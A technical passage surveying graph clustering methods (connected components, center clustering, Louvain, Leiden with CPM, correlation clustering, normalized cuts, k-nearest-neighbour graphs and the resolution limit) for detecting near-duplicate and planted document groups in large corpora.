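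The nodes in this audit are steps or passages within documents, not whole documents. Zheng and Xu built three graphs for each corpus. The first joins passages whose wording is identical or whose three-word shingles have a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.85. The second joins all passages from the same document. The third contains both kinds of edge. The table gives the share of passages in the largest component.

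| Corpus | Passages | Content edges | Same-document edges | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2Dial (government services) | 31,602 | 1.3% | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| MyFixit (repair guides) | 235,549 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 41.6% |
| Human Know-How (how-to articles) | 80,286 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| OpenPI (how-to articles) | 4,050 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 10.6% |
| X-WLP (laboratory protocols) | 3,915 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 10.4% |
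| WIQA (descriptions of processes) | 2,557 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

The combined graph links passages that are in the same document and passages that are identical, so a path can go from any passage in one document, through an identical pair, to every passage in a second document. Doc2Dial documents average 65 passages, so a single repeated sentence can connect about 130 passages.

To decide which corpora had collapsed, Zheng and Xu used four criteria. Three set limits of 1%, 20% and one third on the largest component. The fourth requires at least 30 "effective" components, a count that gives little weight to tiny ones:

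N_eff = 1 / Σ_j p_j²

where p_j is the share of passages in component j. Doc2Dial's combined graph has 18 components but an effective number of only 1.02, because one of them contains almost everything. A corpus counted as collapsed if each separate graph met at least three criteria and the combined graph failed at least three. Doc2Dial and MyFixit did, and the other four corpora did not. Two out of six is not an estimate of how often this happens, because Zheng and Xu already knew about MyFixit when they chose the corpora.

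The cause of the collapse is unclear. The number of content edges between different documents, divided by the number of documents, separated the two collapsed corpora from the rest. But so did the average number of edges per passage, and the two measures ranked the corpora almost identically. The collapse could therefore come from the edges between different documents in particular or from the overall density of edges.

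At least in MyFixit, the choice of relations affected the size of the largest component far more than the similarity threshold did. Lowering the threshold from exact matching to 0.50 made the largest component of the content graph about four times as large, while adding same-document edges at the 0.85 threshold made it about 240 times as large. Someone searching for coordinated content through similar wording, shared websites and shared authors could compute the components for each relation separately before combining them in one graph, to see whether the combination is what merges the groups.

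### Grouping around a hub

The simplest remedies require each document to resemble a fixed member of its group, or limit how long a chain of linked documents can get. Center clustering takes the first approach. Lauren, White and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Probabilistic linkage with graphs*, along with ten other algorithms that they tested on records of people. The algorithm sorts the edges from most to least similar and goes through the list once. When a document first appears in the list, it joins the group of an existing hub if it is linked to one, and otherwise becomes the hub of a new group. Every other member of a group must have a direct edge to the hub.

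In the toy corpus, R1 becomes the hub for R2 and R3, and P1 becomes the hub for P2 and P3. The edge N–R1 then adds the roundup to the first group. The last edge, N–P1, changes nothing because both pages already have a group. But the same rule breaks up correct groups whose members aren't all similar to the hub. On one set of 50,000 records, center clustering had 99% precision but found only 56% of the true matches, while connected components had 94% precision and found 82%. A variant called merge-center joins two groups if a member of one has an edge to the hub of the other. It recovers many of the lost matches but brings back the chaining, and Lauren and colleagues found no notable improvement over connected components.

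Shenoy and colleagues keep union-find but block some mergers. For each group, the program stores a lower bound, derived from the triangle inequality, on the similarity between the root and any member. If two groups have bounds x and y, and their roots have similarity s, any two documents in the merged group have a similarity of at least x + y + s − 2. The program merges the groups only if this value is at least 0.40. For example, when x = y = 0.80, it merges them if s = 0.90, which gives 0.50, but not if s = 0.75, which gives 0.35.

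The researchers ran this on more than ten million clinical notes with an edge threshold of 0.75 and found 13,233 groups, the largest with 9,849 notes. Hospital notes contain a lot of copied and templated text, so a group of that size is not necessarily a mistake. But the bound is conservative and the result depends on the order in which the program processes the pairs, so some documents with a similarity above 0.75 end up in different groups.

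A third approach finds components first and then divides them. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (Gusev and Xu, 2020) describes its use on eight billion images at Pinterest. The program picks a random image from each component and uses a trained classifier to compare it with all the others in that component. Images that score above a threshold form a group with it, and the program repeats the process on the rest. The system found about 900 million groups, with an average of six images each. Gusev and Xu did not report how many false mergers were corrected by dividing the components.

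On the toy component of seven, this method usually works. If the program starts with R2, it removes the three press releases, and the planted pages stay together. But one time in seven, it starts with N. It then removes N together with R1 and P1, the only pages N resembles, and leaves R2 with R3 and P2 with P3. This splits the planted pages into two groups, one of which also contains a press release.

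### Scoring a whole division

Community detection takes into account the other edges around each edge. An algorithm that scores whole divisions of the graph can distinguish two dense groups joined by a single edge from one dense group.

The Louvain algorithm maximizes a score called modularity, which compares the weight of the edges inside each group with the weight one would expect if the edges were rearranged at random and every document kept its degree:

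Q = Σ_groups [ L/m − γ(D/2m)² ]

L is the total weight of the edges inside a group, D is the total degree of its members, and m is the total weight of all edges in the graph. The resolution, γ, is 1 in the basic version, and raising it produces smaller groups. In the toy graph, m is 6.99. Putting all seven pages in one group gives Q = 1 − 1 = 0. Q is 0.370 when the planted pages form one group and the press releases and N form another. Moving N into the planted group raises Q to 0.381.

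Louvain searches for a division with a high Q by alternating between two phases. Each document starts in its own group. In the first phase, the algorithm visits the documents in random order and moves each to the neighbouring group that raises Q the most, until no single move raises Q. In the second, it merges each group into a single node and adds up the weights of the edges between groups. It then repeats both phases on this smaller graph.

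This can leave a group in disconnected pieces, for instance when the document that held it together moves to another group. Before the shrinking step, the Leiden algorithm adds a phase that re-examines each group and may split it. Leiden guarantees that every final group is connected.

Modularity also depends on the size of the whole graph. In a graph with a total degree of 50 million, the expected weight between two documents of degree 7 is 49 divided by 50 million, or about one millionth. With γ = 1, the penalty for grouping them is negligible, and almost any edge can justify a merger. Lauren and colleagues got their best results on seven million records with γ = 150,000, which would raise the penalty in this illustration to about 0.15. (The next section returns to this problem, known as the resolution limit.)

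Leiden can avoid the problem by maximizing a different score, the constant Potts model (CPM). This charges the same amount γ for every pair of documents in a group, whatever the size of the graph:

H = Σ (w_ij − γ), over all pairs i, j in the same group

Merging two groups of 1,000 documents connected by one edge of weight 1 would add 1 to the score and subtract a million times γ, so any γ above one millionth keeps them separate. The best γ on the seven million records was 0.12. At that value, the toy graph scores 4.47 as a single group, 5.09 with N among the planted pages, and 5.10 with N among the press releases.

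CPM also divides the chain of ten daily copies. The chain scores 1.80 as one group and 4.16 under the best division, which has two runs of three copies and one of four. The run of four can come first, second or last with the same score, so where the program cuts is arbitrary. Gusev and Xu illustrate the same difficulty with a picture of a cat that turns into a dog through a series of tiny changes. Each picture is a near-duplicate of the next, and the series has no obvious dividing point.

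Label propagation groups documents without using a score. Every document starts with its own label and repeatedly adopts the most common label among its neighbours, with heavier edges counting for more in some versions. The process stops when every document's label is the most common among its neighbours, and documents with the same label form a group. If a single edge joins two large groups, the documents at its ends normally keep their own group's label, because each has many neighbours in its own group and only one in the other. The method has no resolution parameter to tune, but it breaks ties at random and its results vary more from run to run.

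Correlation clustering instead treats each pair of pages as either similar or dissimilar and looks for the grouping with the fewest mistakes. A mistake is a similar pair split between groups or a dissimilar pair placed in the same group. Putting all seven toy pages together makes 13 mistakes. Separating the planted pages from the other four makes three, and also giving the roundup, N, its own group makes two. Modularity puts the roundup with the planted pages, CPM puts it with the press releases, and correlation clustering isolates it, but all three methods separate the press releases from the planted pages.

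Finding the best correlation clustering is computationally hard, and Lauren and colleagues left it out of their tests because it didn't scale and they found no accessible code. On an unweighted graph, CPM with γ = 0.5 ranks divisions in the same order as correlation clustering, so running Leiden with that setting can approximate it. Both scores treat pairs that the program never compared as dissimilar, so they need care with hashed graphs.

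Community detection also can't make up for a graph full of weak edges. Shenoy and colleagues ran Louvain on a test set of 1,021 notes, about half of them edited copies. It grouped together 1,693 pairs with a similarity below 0.40, while their modified union-find grouped none. The pairs they report inside Louvain's groups total 6,388, which is also the number of candidate pairs in the graph, so Louvain apparently kept every candidate pair together. They count the result against Louvain, but removing edges below a similarity threshold first would probably have changed it.

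### Comparing again before merging

The missing comparisons can also be made before groups merge, as Pavani and colleagues do in two stages. First, each record joins the group of its highest-scoring neighbour. Then the program finds pairs of groups connected by at least one edge, picks up to three representatives from each group, and compares them across the two groups, making at most nine comparisons. If any pair of representatives scores below the threshold or breaks a fixed rule, such as one against different telephone numbers, the groups stay separate. In the toy corpus, R1 and P1 score below 0.40, so comparing them would be enough to block the merger that N caused.

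Their tests on six public datasets compared this verified merge with a form of center clustering and with connected components. The scores are F1 over pairs, where 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Records | Center | Components | Verified merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 864 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cora (citations) | 1,879 | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
| Geographic settlements | 3,054 | 0.889 | 0.771 | 0.972 |
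| DBLP-Scholar (citations) | 66,879 | 0.424 | 0.371 | 0.477 |
| MusicBrainz (music) | 193,750 | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.277 |
| NCV (structured records) | 5,000,000 | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.667 |

On the two largest datasets, common values linked so many records that the components were useless. Verification prevented this on NCV but did worse than plain center clustering on MusicBrainz. The new comparisons use the same classifier as the old ones, so a classifier that makes many false matches will also produce many false merges. On Cora, by contrast, chaining recovers true matches that center clustering misses.

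Pavani and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that components are safe when the precision of the first stage is above 0.9 and create giant groups when it is below 0.5. Their results don't fit this rule well. On the geographic data, precision was 0.994, yet components lowered F1 from 0.889 to 0.771. On DBLP-Scholar, precision was 0.411, but F1 fell less, from 0.424 to 0.371.

### Eleven algorithms on records of people

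The most thorough comparison of these methods comes from record linkage, where researchers group database entries that refer to the same person. Lauren and colleagues compared the methods on three synthetic datasets and one real one. Of the synthetic datasets, FEBRL3 has 5,000 records with at most five duplicates of any original, while Historical 50K and Synthetic 7M contain copies of Wikidata records of real historical people, with errors added. The real dataset contains 6.9 million records from South Africa's national HIV cohort, in which about 85% of entries lack a unique identifier.

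Each edge carries an estimated probability that two records match. As with LSH, the programs compared only some pairs, in this case records that shared a detail such as a first name or date of birth. The missing pairs limited how well every algorithm could perform.

Lauren and colleagues also changed how to count errors. The usual measure is calculated over all pairs, and a group of n records contains n(n − 1)/2 of them. A group of 100 therefore counts for 4,950 pairs, while 50 groups of two, with the same total number of records, count for only 50. They instead pick one random reference record in each group and check the others against it, so the group of 100 counts for 99 checks. For recall, they pick the reference from each true group and check whether the algorithm put the other members with it. For precision, they pick it from each group the algorithm produced and check whether the other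 members belong to the same true group. They average the results over five random choices.

A false merger can look serious or minor depending on how precision is measured. Suppose a program wrongly merges two groups of 1,000 documents each but also finds 10,000 correct groups of two. Precision over pairs is 50%, while precision by reference is about 92%. Precision by reference better describes how many documents are in the wrong place, but precision over pairs is more sensitive to giant groups, which may be what an analyst most needs to know about.

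The next table gives F1 scores (out of 100) for connected components and for the best algorithm on each dataset. The error cut is the share of the gap between components and the ceiling that the best algorithm closed. (The figure for FEBRL3 is calculated from the published scores.)

| Dataset | Best algorithm | Components | Best | Ceiling | Error cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEBRL3 | Leiden, CPM | 98.6 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 47% |
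| Historical 50K | Leiden, modularity | 87.4 | 93.1 | 96.1 | 65.9% |
| Synthetic 7M | Leiden, modularity | 93.8 | 95.6 | 97.3 | 49.9% |
| HIV cohort | Leiden, CPM | 93.9 | 95.5 | 98.4 | 36.8% |

Louvain was close behind, with a cut of 49.6% on Synthetic 7M, and label propagation also did well. Most of the improvement came from finding more true matches rather than from breaking up false groups. On Historical 50K, recall rose from 81.5% to 91.2%, while precision rose only from 94.3% to 95.2%. This is probably because connected components work only with a strict threshold. Their best setting on Historical 50K discarded every edge with a match probability below 0.93, and many of those edges were correct. Community detection can keep weaker edges because a few wrong ones do less harm. Using a strict threshold to prevent chaining therefore leads to missed duplicates, which can't be detected by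 inspecting the groups.

These figures include two additional steps. The program drops edges below a low threshold before clustering, and afterwards it merges any two groups connected by a very strong edge. The steps made little difference on the smaller datasets, but on the HIV cohort they raised Louvain's score from 92.4 to 95.2, compared with 93.9 for components. The second step would be risky in a document graph because it again lets a single edge merge two groups.

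Most of these methods are fast enough to be practical. On the HIV cohort, finding connected components took 18 seconds, Louvain and Leiden took two to three minutes, and label propagation took nine and a half. An older method, which repeatedly removes the weakest edge until no two records in a group are too far apart, took about an hour. Markov clustering, which simulates random walks on the graph, had the best accuracy of the established methods. It took 30 seconds on Historical 50K, compared with 0.7 seconds for Louvain and Leiden. Walktrap had not finished on the larger datasets after 72 hours.

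Three of the best methods involve random choices, so Lauren and colleagues ran each one five times on the HIV cohort. The share of groups that stayed exactly the same was 99.3% for Leiden with CPM, 99.5% for Leiden with modularity, 98.7% for Louvain and 95.3% for label propagation. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable, but it doesn't make an unstable group more trustworthy.

### From people to documents

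Lauren and colleagues caution that performance on other kinds of data is not yet known. Each synthetic person in their data has at most a few dozen records, while a web page can have thousands of copies. Their edge weights are match probabilities, so a resolution of 0.12 would mean something different in a document graph weighted by Jaccard or cosine similarity.

Matching records of people also differs from finding near-duplicates in what counts as a correct group. If records A and B describe the same person, and so do B and C, then A and C must as well. A chain of links that joins records of two different people therefore contains at least one wrong link. Near-duplication isn't transitive in this way, as the ten daily copies show, so even perfect similarity scores don't determine where a group should end. The NEWS-COPY dataset avoids this problem by counting articles as duplicates only if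 they come from the same original. On that dataset, community detection helped with the hashed graph but not with the bi-encoder's.

Tuning is harder to transfer to a search for planted documents. Lauren and colleagues chose each algorithm's settings to maximize accuracy on records with known identities, and mostly reported scores on the same records. Scores differed by 0.1 points or less on another 6.9 million records from the HIV cohort, so overfitting was probably slight, but these records were the same kind of data. Someone looking for planted documents rarely has labelled examples from the corpus they are searching, and an attacker can vary the number of pages and their similarity to suit the defender's settings.

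## How do the type of graph and the demand for balanced groups change what is found?

Another family of clustering methods splits a graph in two where the total weight of the edges between the two sides is lowest, then repeats the step to get more groups. These methods suit a search for the main subjects of a corpus. But most of them favour parts of similar size, so they may not separate a handful of planted pages from the rest of the corpus. How much this matters depends on how the method scores a split, the type of graph, and settings such as k.

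### Four scores for a cut

Suppose a program divides the documents into two sets, A and B. The cut is the total weight of the edges between them:

cut(A, B) = Σ w_ij, over all i in A and j in B

The minimum cut is the division with the lowest total. It is rarely useful on its own, because separating a page that has only one edge costs only that edge. Three other scores correct for this by including the sizes of the two sides:

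ratio cut = cut(A, B) × (1/|A| + 1/|B|)

normalized cut = cut(A, B) × (1/vol(A) + 1/vol(B))

Cheeger cut = cut(A, B) / min(vol(A), vol(B))

Here |A| is the number of documents in A, and vol(A), the volume of A, is the sum of their degrees. Lower scores are better, and a very small side raises all three. Qian, Saligrama and Zhao (2011), in *Graph Construction for Learning with Unbalanced Data*, explain that the extra term is there to avoid single-document groups. The term is a drawback when the analyst wants to find a small group.

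Suppose a graph has two topics of 1,000 documents each, and every edge has weight 1. Each topic has a volume (total degree) of 10,000, so the average document has ten edges, and 200 edges join the topics. Five documents in the first topic are planted. All ten possible edges between them are present, and five more edges connect them to other documents in the topic, so their volume is 2 × 10 + 5 = 25.

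Separating the planted set gives a normalized cut of 5 × (1/25 + 1/19,975) = 0.20. Separating the topics gives 200 × (1/10,000 + 1/10,000) = 0.04. The table also shows the other scores and two more divisions.

| What the division separates from the rest | Cut | Ratio cut | Normalized cut | Cheeger cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One topic | 200 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| The five planted documents | 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
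| One page with a single edge | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Five unconnected pages with ten edges each | 50 | 10.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The plain cut ranks the planted set above the topics because separating the planted set cuts 5 edges, compared with 200 for the topics. It would not find the planted set, though, if any page had fewer than 5 edges. The other three scores rank the topics first.

Ratio cut and normalized cut respond differently when the planted set changes. If the planted set had only one outward edge, its ratio cut would fall to 0.20, below that of the topics. Its normalized cut would be 0.048, still above that of the topics, because the five planted documents have few edges and a volume of 21, while five average documents have a volume of 50. But ratio cut ignores the edges inside a group. If every planted page has one outward edge, the ratio cut never falls below 1, however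 many pages the attacker plants. In the same case, the normalized cut is roughly 1/n for n fully connected pages, so it falls below that of the topics once there are about 26 pages.

These scores can still distinguish the planted set from other groups of its own size. Its Cheeger cut is 0.20, compared with 1.00 for five unconnected pages. The problem arises when groups of five are ranked against groups of a thousand.

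### Balance constraints

A balance constraint forbids very unequal parts. Chhabra (2026), in *BuffCut*, which describes a program for dividing very large graphs, uses the standard form. With n documents, q parts and a tolerance ε, no part may contain more than

⌈(1 + ε) × n/q⌉

documents, where the brackets mean rounding up. Subject to this limit, the program looks for the division that cuts the fewest edges.

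If the 2,000 documents above are split into two parts with a tolerance of 3%, each part can hold at most 1,030 documents. Putting the planted set in its own part would leave 1,995 documents in the other, so the rule excludes that division whatever its score. Allowing it would require a tolerance of at least 99.5%.

The formula sets no minimum size, so dividing the corpus into more parts eventually makes room for a small one. With 20 parts, the limit is 103 documents per part. Nineteen full parts hold 1,957 documents, so the smallest possible part has 43. With 40 parts, the limit is 52, and a part of five is allowed. Even then, the program's objective does not favour creating it, because isolating the planted set cuts five edges that would stay intact if the set were left among its neighbours. The limit can also break up large groups. If the corpus contained 200 copies of one page, the program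 would have to split them, because no part could hold more than 103 documents even with only 20 parts.

### Why the same score gives different groups on different graphs

The best division also depends on the type of graph. Maier, von Luxburg and Hein (2011), in *How the result of graph clustering methods depends on the construction*, compared threshold graphs with k-nearest-neighbour graphs. They assumed the data were points drawn at random from a space with denser and sparser regions, and calculated the limits of the normalized cut and the Cheeger cut as the number of points grows. These limits differ between the two graph types, so more data does not make their best divisions agree.

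Let p be the density of points, d the number of dimensions and S the boundary between A and B. Apart from constant factors, the limits for graphs with unweighted edges are:

| | Threshold graph | k-nearest-neighbour graph |
|---|---|---|
| Cut along S | ∫_S p² | ∫_S p^(1 − 1/d) |
| Volume of A | ∫_A p² | ∫_A p |

The difference comes from how many edges a document has and how long they are. On a threshold graph, a document has an edge to everything within a fixed distance, so its degree is proportional to the density p around it. The number of documents near the boundary is also proportional to p, so the product of the two is proportional to p².

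On a k-nearest-neighbour graph, every document has about k edges wherever it lies. In a dense region these edges are short, so only documents close to the boundary have edges that cross it. Edge length is proportional to p^(−1/d), where p is the density of documents and d is the dimension of the space. The number of edges crossing each unit of boundary area is proportional to this length times the density, which is p^(1 − 1/d).

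Moving a boundary into a region ten times as dense multiplies the cut by 100 on a threshold graph. On a k-nearest-neighbour graph, it multiplies the cut by 3.2 in two dimensions and 8.9 in twenty, and has no effect in one. A threshold graph therefore penalizes boundaries through dense regions more heavily. It also gives documents in dense regions more volume, which changes what counts as a balanced division.

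A group of copies has the same effect. This example uses the two topics without the planted set and adds 200 copies of a single page to the first topic, with 200 edges in total between the copies and other documents there. On a threshold graph, each copy has edges to the other 199, and the copies have a volume of 40,000, about twice that of all other documents combined. Separating the copies gives a normalized cut of 0.015, which is better than the 0.024 for separating the topics. On a k-nearest-neighbour graph of the same documents with k = 10, each copy has only about 20 edges to other copies, and their volume is about 4,100. Separating the topics is now better, with a normalized cut of 0.034 compared with 0.059 for separating the copies.

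Maier and colleagues checked their theory on samples of 2,000 points from three overlapping clusters, in one and two dimensions. They used spectral clustering, the usual way to search for a low normalized cut. As von Luxburg explains, the method solves (D − W)u = λDu, where W is the matrix of edge weights and D is the diagonal matrix of degrees. Each solution u with a small λ assigns every document a number, and documents joined by heavy edges get similar numbers. An ordinary clustering algorithm then groups the documents by these numbers.

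When the researchers repeated the test on new samples with the same type of graph, at most about 0.5% of points changed groups. Switching between the two graph types changed the group of 35% of points in one dimension and 49% in two dimensions. With two groups, the largest possible difference is 50%. Most of the change came from the middle cluster, which joined the left group on one type of graph and the right group on the other. The effect also appeared with only two clusters.

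The researchers designed these examples to show the effect and say they have little intuition about how often it occurs in practice. The proofs also assume a smooth, bounded density, which a pile of identical documents does not have. If edge weights fall quickly enough with distance, the long edges hardly count, and the k-nearest-neighbour graph has the same limit as the threshold graph.

### When one group is much smaller than the other

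Qian and colleagues tested both graph types on a sample in which one cluster held 85% of the points and a nearby cluster held 15%. The natural boundary was the sparse region between the clusters. On the k-nearest-neighbour graph, spectral clustering instead cut through the larger cluster and produced two groups of about equal size. On the threshold graph, it separated a few outliers from the rest of the points. An outlier beyond the threshold distance from every other point has no edges, so separating it removes no edges and the cut scores zero, even after correcting for group size.

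The first mistake follows from the formula for ratio cut, which multiplies the number of cut edges by a size term. For n points, that term is (1/0.15 + 1/0.85)/n = 7.84/n at the natural boundary and 4/n at an equal division. The equal division therefore has the lower ratio cut unless it cuts at least 1.96 times as many edges. For a group of five in 2,000 documents, the size term is about 401/n, so the threshold rises to about 100 times as many edges. In the two-topic example, the equal division cut only 40 times as many.

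The remedy proposed by Qian and colleagues is to give documents in sparse regions fewer edges. Their method ranks each document by the share of documents that lie in sparser surroundings, R, and joins it to a number of neighbours that rises with R, for example

k × (1/3 + 2R²)

Documents near the natural boundary had an R of about 0.2 and 0.41k neighbours, while those near the equal division had an R of about 0.7 and 1.31k neighbours. This makes the value of the wrong cut more than three times as large relative to that of the right one.

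The method could help recover a minority topic, but it is poorly suited to finding five planted pages. Pages in a tight group have a high R, so with k = 30 a planted page could get up to 70 neighbours, only four of which can be in its own group. Qian and colleagues also build several graphs with different settings, discard any division with a part below a minimum size, and choose the remaining division with the lowest plain cut.

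### Choosing k

A larger k makes each group more tightly connected but also creates more edges between groups. *Optimal construction of k-nearest neighbor graphs for identifying noisy clusters* (Maier, Hein and von Luxburg, 2009) derives which k is most likely to make the connected components match the true groups, defined as connected regions where the density exceeds some value t.

A k in proportion to log n is enough to hold the groups together, and many researchers had assumed that this was also the best choice. The analysis found that the best k is much larger and grows in proportion to n itself. For a single group, it is

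k = 1 + (n − 1)ρ / (2 + t/(4^d × p_max))

where p_max is the highest density in the group. To understand ρ, draw a ball around any document in the group, with a radius equal to the gap between this group and the nearest other one. The ball contains at least a share ρ of all documents. It cannot contain documents from another group, so ρn is at most about the size of the group, and the best k is at most about half of that. The researchers advise making k as large as computing resources allow.

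This advice assumes that each group makes up a fixed share of the corpus, and it fails for small groups. The best k could be as high as 500 for a topic of 1,000 documents, but is about ten at most for a group of 20. To find every group at once, the formula uses the smallest ρ of any group, so the hardest group to isolate determines k. With five planted pages among 2,000 documents, there may be no suitable value of k. Each planted page has only four neighbours in its own group, while the natural logarithm of 2,000 is 7.6, so a k large enough to hold the topics together is probably too large for the planted set.

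With k = 10, each of the five planted pages has at least six nearest neighbors outside the planted set. If two pages are connected whenever either is among the other's nearest neighbors, the planted set has at least 30 outward edges instead of five, and its normalized cut rises from 0.20 to about 0.60.

A mutual graph can prevent this. If the outside pages all have ten closer neighbours of their own, they list no planted page in return, so none of the 30 edges survives and the planted set becomes a separate component. Maier and colleagues found a similar advantage in theory. In a mutual graph, the chance of isolating a group depends only on that group's own density and its distance from others. In the "either" variant, a badly separated group elsewhere can also reduce it. They recommend the mutual graph for finding the most distinct groups, and found little difference when the aim is to find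 all of them. (Whether mutual edges help to find poisoned documents in practice is a matter for the later section on retrieval corpora.)

Their procedure for noisy data has a further step that would delete a planted set. After removing documents in sparse regions, it discards every component with fewer than δn documents, to get rid of small groups that arise by chance. With δ at 1% and 2,000 documents, it discards any component with fewer than 20.

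### Groups larger than k

A duplicate group larger than k has the opposite problem, because its members have too few edges to show that they belong together. In the earlier example of 200 identical pages and k = 10, a threshold graph would join all 19,900 pairs. On the k-nearest-neighbour graph, each page can list only ten of the 199 others. All 199 are equally close, so the result depends on how the software breaks ties.

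If each page's 10 neighbors are chosen at random from the other 199 pages, the "either" variant has about 1,950 edges, roughly 10% of the pairs. The pages almost certainly form one component, but they are far from a clique. The mutual variant has only about 50 edges, because each page on another page's list has a 10/199 chance of listing it in return. About 60% of the pages have no mutual edges, and the rest form small fragments.

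If the software breaks ties by document number, each page's ten nearest neighbors are the ten lowest-numbered other pages. In the mutual graph, pages 1 to 11 then form a clique and the other 189 pages have no edges, so an analyst would see one group of 11 pages and 189 pages that appear unique.

Near-duplicates usually have fewer exact ties, so their lists match more often, but each list is still limited to k neighbours. The mutual graph can also leave out pages related to a large group. If someone adds a reworded version to the 200 copies, its list will contain ten of them, but none of their lists will contain it, because each copy already has more than ten identical neighbours.

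One solution is to merge exact copies into a single node before building the graph and record how many there were, so that the k neighbours are k different texts. Another, which Silcock and colleagues used on newspapers, is to combine a similarity threshold with a k larger than any expected group. Merging takes less computation but handles only exact copies, so large groups of lightly edited pages still need the second method.

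### The resolution limit

Community detection does not require equal parts, but modularity can still miss small groups. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, worked out when this happens. With the basic setting γ = 1, merging two groups raises modularity when

e > D₁D₂ / 2m

where e is the weight of the edges between the groups, D₁ and D₂ are their total degrees, and m is the total edge weight of the graph. The right-hand side is the expected weight between them, which shrinks as the rest of the graph grows.

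Their numerical example has 30 cliques of five nodes each, arranged in a ring with one edge between neighbours. Each clique has ten internal edges and two edges to its neighbours, so its total degree is 22, and the graph has 330 edges. The expected weight between two neighbouring cliques is 22 × 22 / 660 = 0.73. The actual weight is 1, so merging them raises modularity. Keeping the cliques separate gives a modularity of 0.876, while merging them in pairs gives 0.888. With 20 of the same cliques in the ring, the expected weight would be 1.1, and they would stay separate.

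The same can happen to the five planted documents in the two-topic graph. They have a total degree of 25, the rest of their topic has 9,975, and five edges join the two. The expected weight between them is 25 × 9,975 / 20,000 ≈ 12.5, more than the actual five, so modularity favours keeping the planted set separate. Adding four unrelated topics of the same size would lower the expected weight to about 4.2, and modularity would then favour merging the planted set into its topic, which would hide it.

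Two equal groups with one edge between them and one edge each to the rest of the graph can merge if each has fewer than √(m/2) internal edges, where m is the number of edges in the whole graph. In a graph with 50 million edges, this limit is 5,000, slightly more than the 4,950 edges in a clique of 100 documents, so one false edge could cause two groups of 100 copies to merge. Groups with many outward edges can merge even when they are much larger, with up to a quarter of the graph's edges inside each.

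Fortunato and Barthélemy suggest running the algorithm again inside each group it finds. In the ring example, this splits the pairs into the original cliques. Suitable edge weights also help, according to *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015). Lauren and colleagues point out that the Louvain and Leiden algorithms partly avoid the problem because they begin by moving single nodes, so two distinct groups are unlikely to merge at that stage. The groups can still merge in later rounds.

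Another option is to raise γ, but a high γ can split large groups, as Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011) showed in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*. In one of their examples, a graph contains two 13-node cliques and a larger group with random internal edges and an average degree of 100. Once the larger group has more than about 230 nodes, no value of γ finds all three groups.

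Their formulas give a similar result for a document graph that contains two planted cliques of five documents, joined by one edge, and a topic of 1,000 documents with an average degree of ten. Keeping the cliques apart requires γ > m/242, while keeping the topic whole requires γ below about m/10,000. No value satisfies both, whatever the size of the graph. This matters because real graphs usually contain groups of very different sizes, as *Community detection in graphs* (2009) notes.

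### What the constant Potts model solves

Because the constant Potts model (CPM) charges the same γ for every pair in a group, merging two groups with n₁ and n₂ documents raises its score when

e > γn₁n₂

Two neighbouring cliques of five in the ring therefore merge only if γ is below 1/25 = 0.04, however many cliques the ring has. For the planted set and the rest of its topic, the threshold is 5 / (5 × 995), or about 0.001. At any higher γ, keeping them separate scores better, regardless of the size of the corpus.

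Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, introduced the constant Potts model (CPM) and a stricter definition of having no resolution limit. Under this definition, a score is free of the limit if any of the groups in a graph's best division, kept while everything else is deleted, are still the best division of what remains. CPM meets this definition, but modularity does not. They also proved that a score that meets it never splits a complete graph, except into single nodes.

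Passing the test doesn't guarantee sensible groups. With γ below 0.04, CPM merges the cliques in the ring as modularity does, though it does so consistently. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) makes the related point that the definition doesn't fully address the problem Fortunato and Barthélemy raised.

A single γ also can't suit every group size. Keeping two planted cliques of five apart requires γ > 0.04. By the estimate that Lancichinetti and Fortunato use, a topic of 1,000 documents with random internal edges can be cut into halves with about 1,250 edges among the 250,000 pairs of documents between them. The topic therefore stays whole only if γ is below about 0.005. In *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues reached the same general conclusion about an earlier Potts method, that one score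 for the whole graph doesn't seem able to find all groups when their sizes vary widely.

Someone looking only for small, dense groups can accept this and set γ to 0.5, for example, even though the topics will split. But γ must also suit the graph. The 200 identical pages on the k-nearest-neighbour graph had edges between only 10% of their pairs, so a γ of 0.5 would break up the most obvious group in the corpus.

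### Dividing a corpus without losing small groups

Balanced parts are useful when several machines process a graph together. The slowest machine holds up the rest, so each should get about the same amount of work. The machines also have to exchange data along the edges between parts, so fewer of these edges are better. Chhabra gives both reasons for minimizing the cut under a balance constraint.

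Balanced parts also help when someone wants to sample evenly across topics. Suppose one part holds 900,000 documents and 100 others hold 1,000 each. Taking 1,000 documents from every part would include every document in the small parts but only one in 900 from the large one. Dividing the large part into narrower topics first would give a more even sample.

Both uses can be combined with a search for small groups if the search comes first. The program can look for near-duplicates and dense groups in the whole graph, replace each group with a single node so that it cannot be split, and then divide the result into balanced parts. It can balance the parts by total weight instead of number of nodes, so that a node standing for 200 copies can have a weight of 200. A group that is too heavy for any part needs separate treatment.

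If the graph is too large to search before dividing it, the program should keep a list of the edges between parts. Each machine can find the connected components in its own part, and a final round of union-find can merge the components that the listed edges join. This gives the same components as a search of the whole graph. In the two-topic example, the final round would read only 200 of the 10,000 edges.

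Finding cliques takes more work. To find every clique that includes one of its documents, a machine also needs copies of that document's neighbours in other parts and of the edges among those neighbours. These copies can take up a lot of storage when some documents have thousands of neighbours.

For community detection, CPM is easier than modularity to use on separate parts of a graph. If no edges run between the parts, the best CPM groups in each part are also the best groups for the whole graph. Modularity depends on the total edge weight of the graph, so processing a part alone can give different groups unless the program uses the whole graph's total weight for every part.

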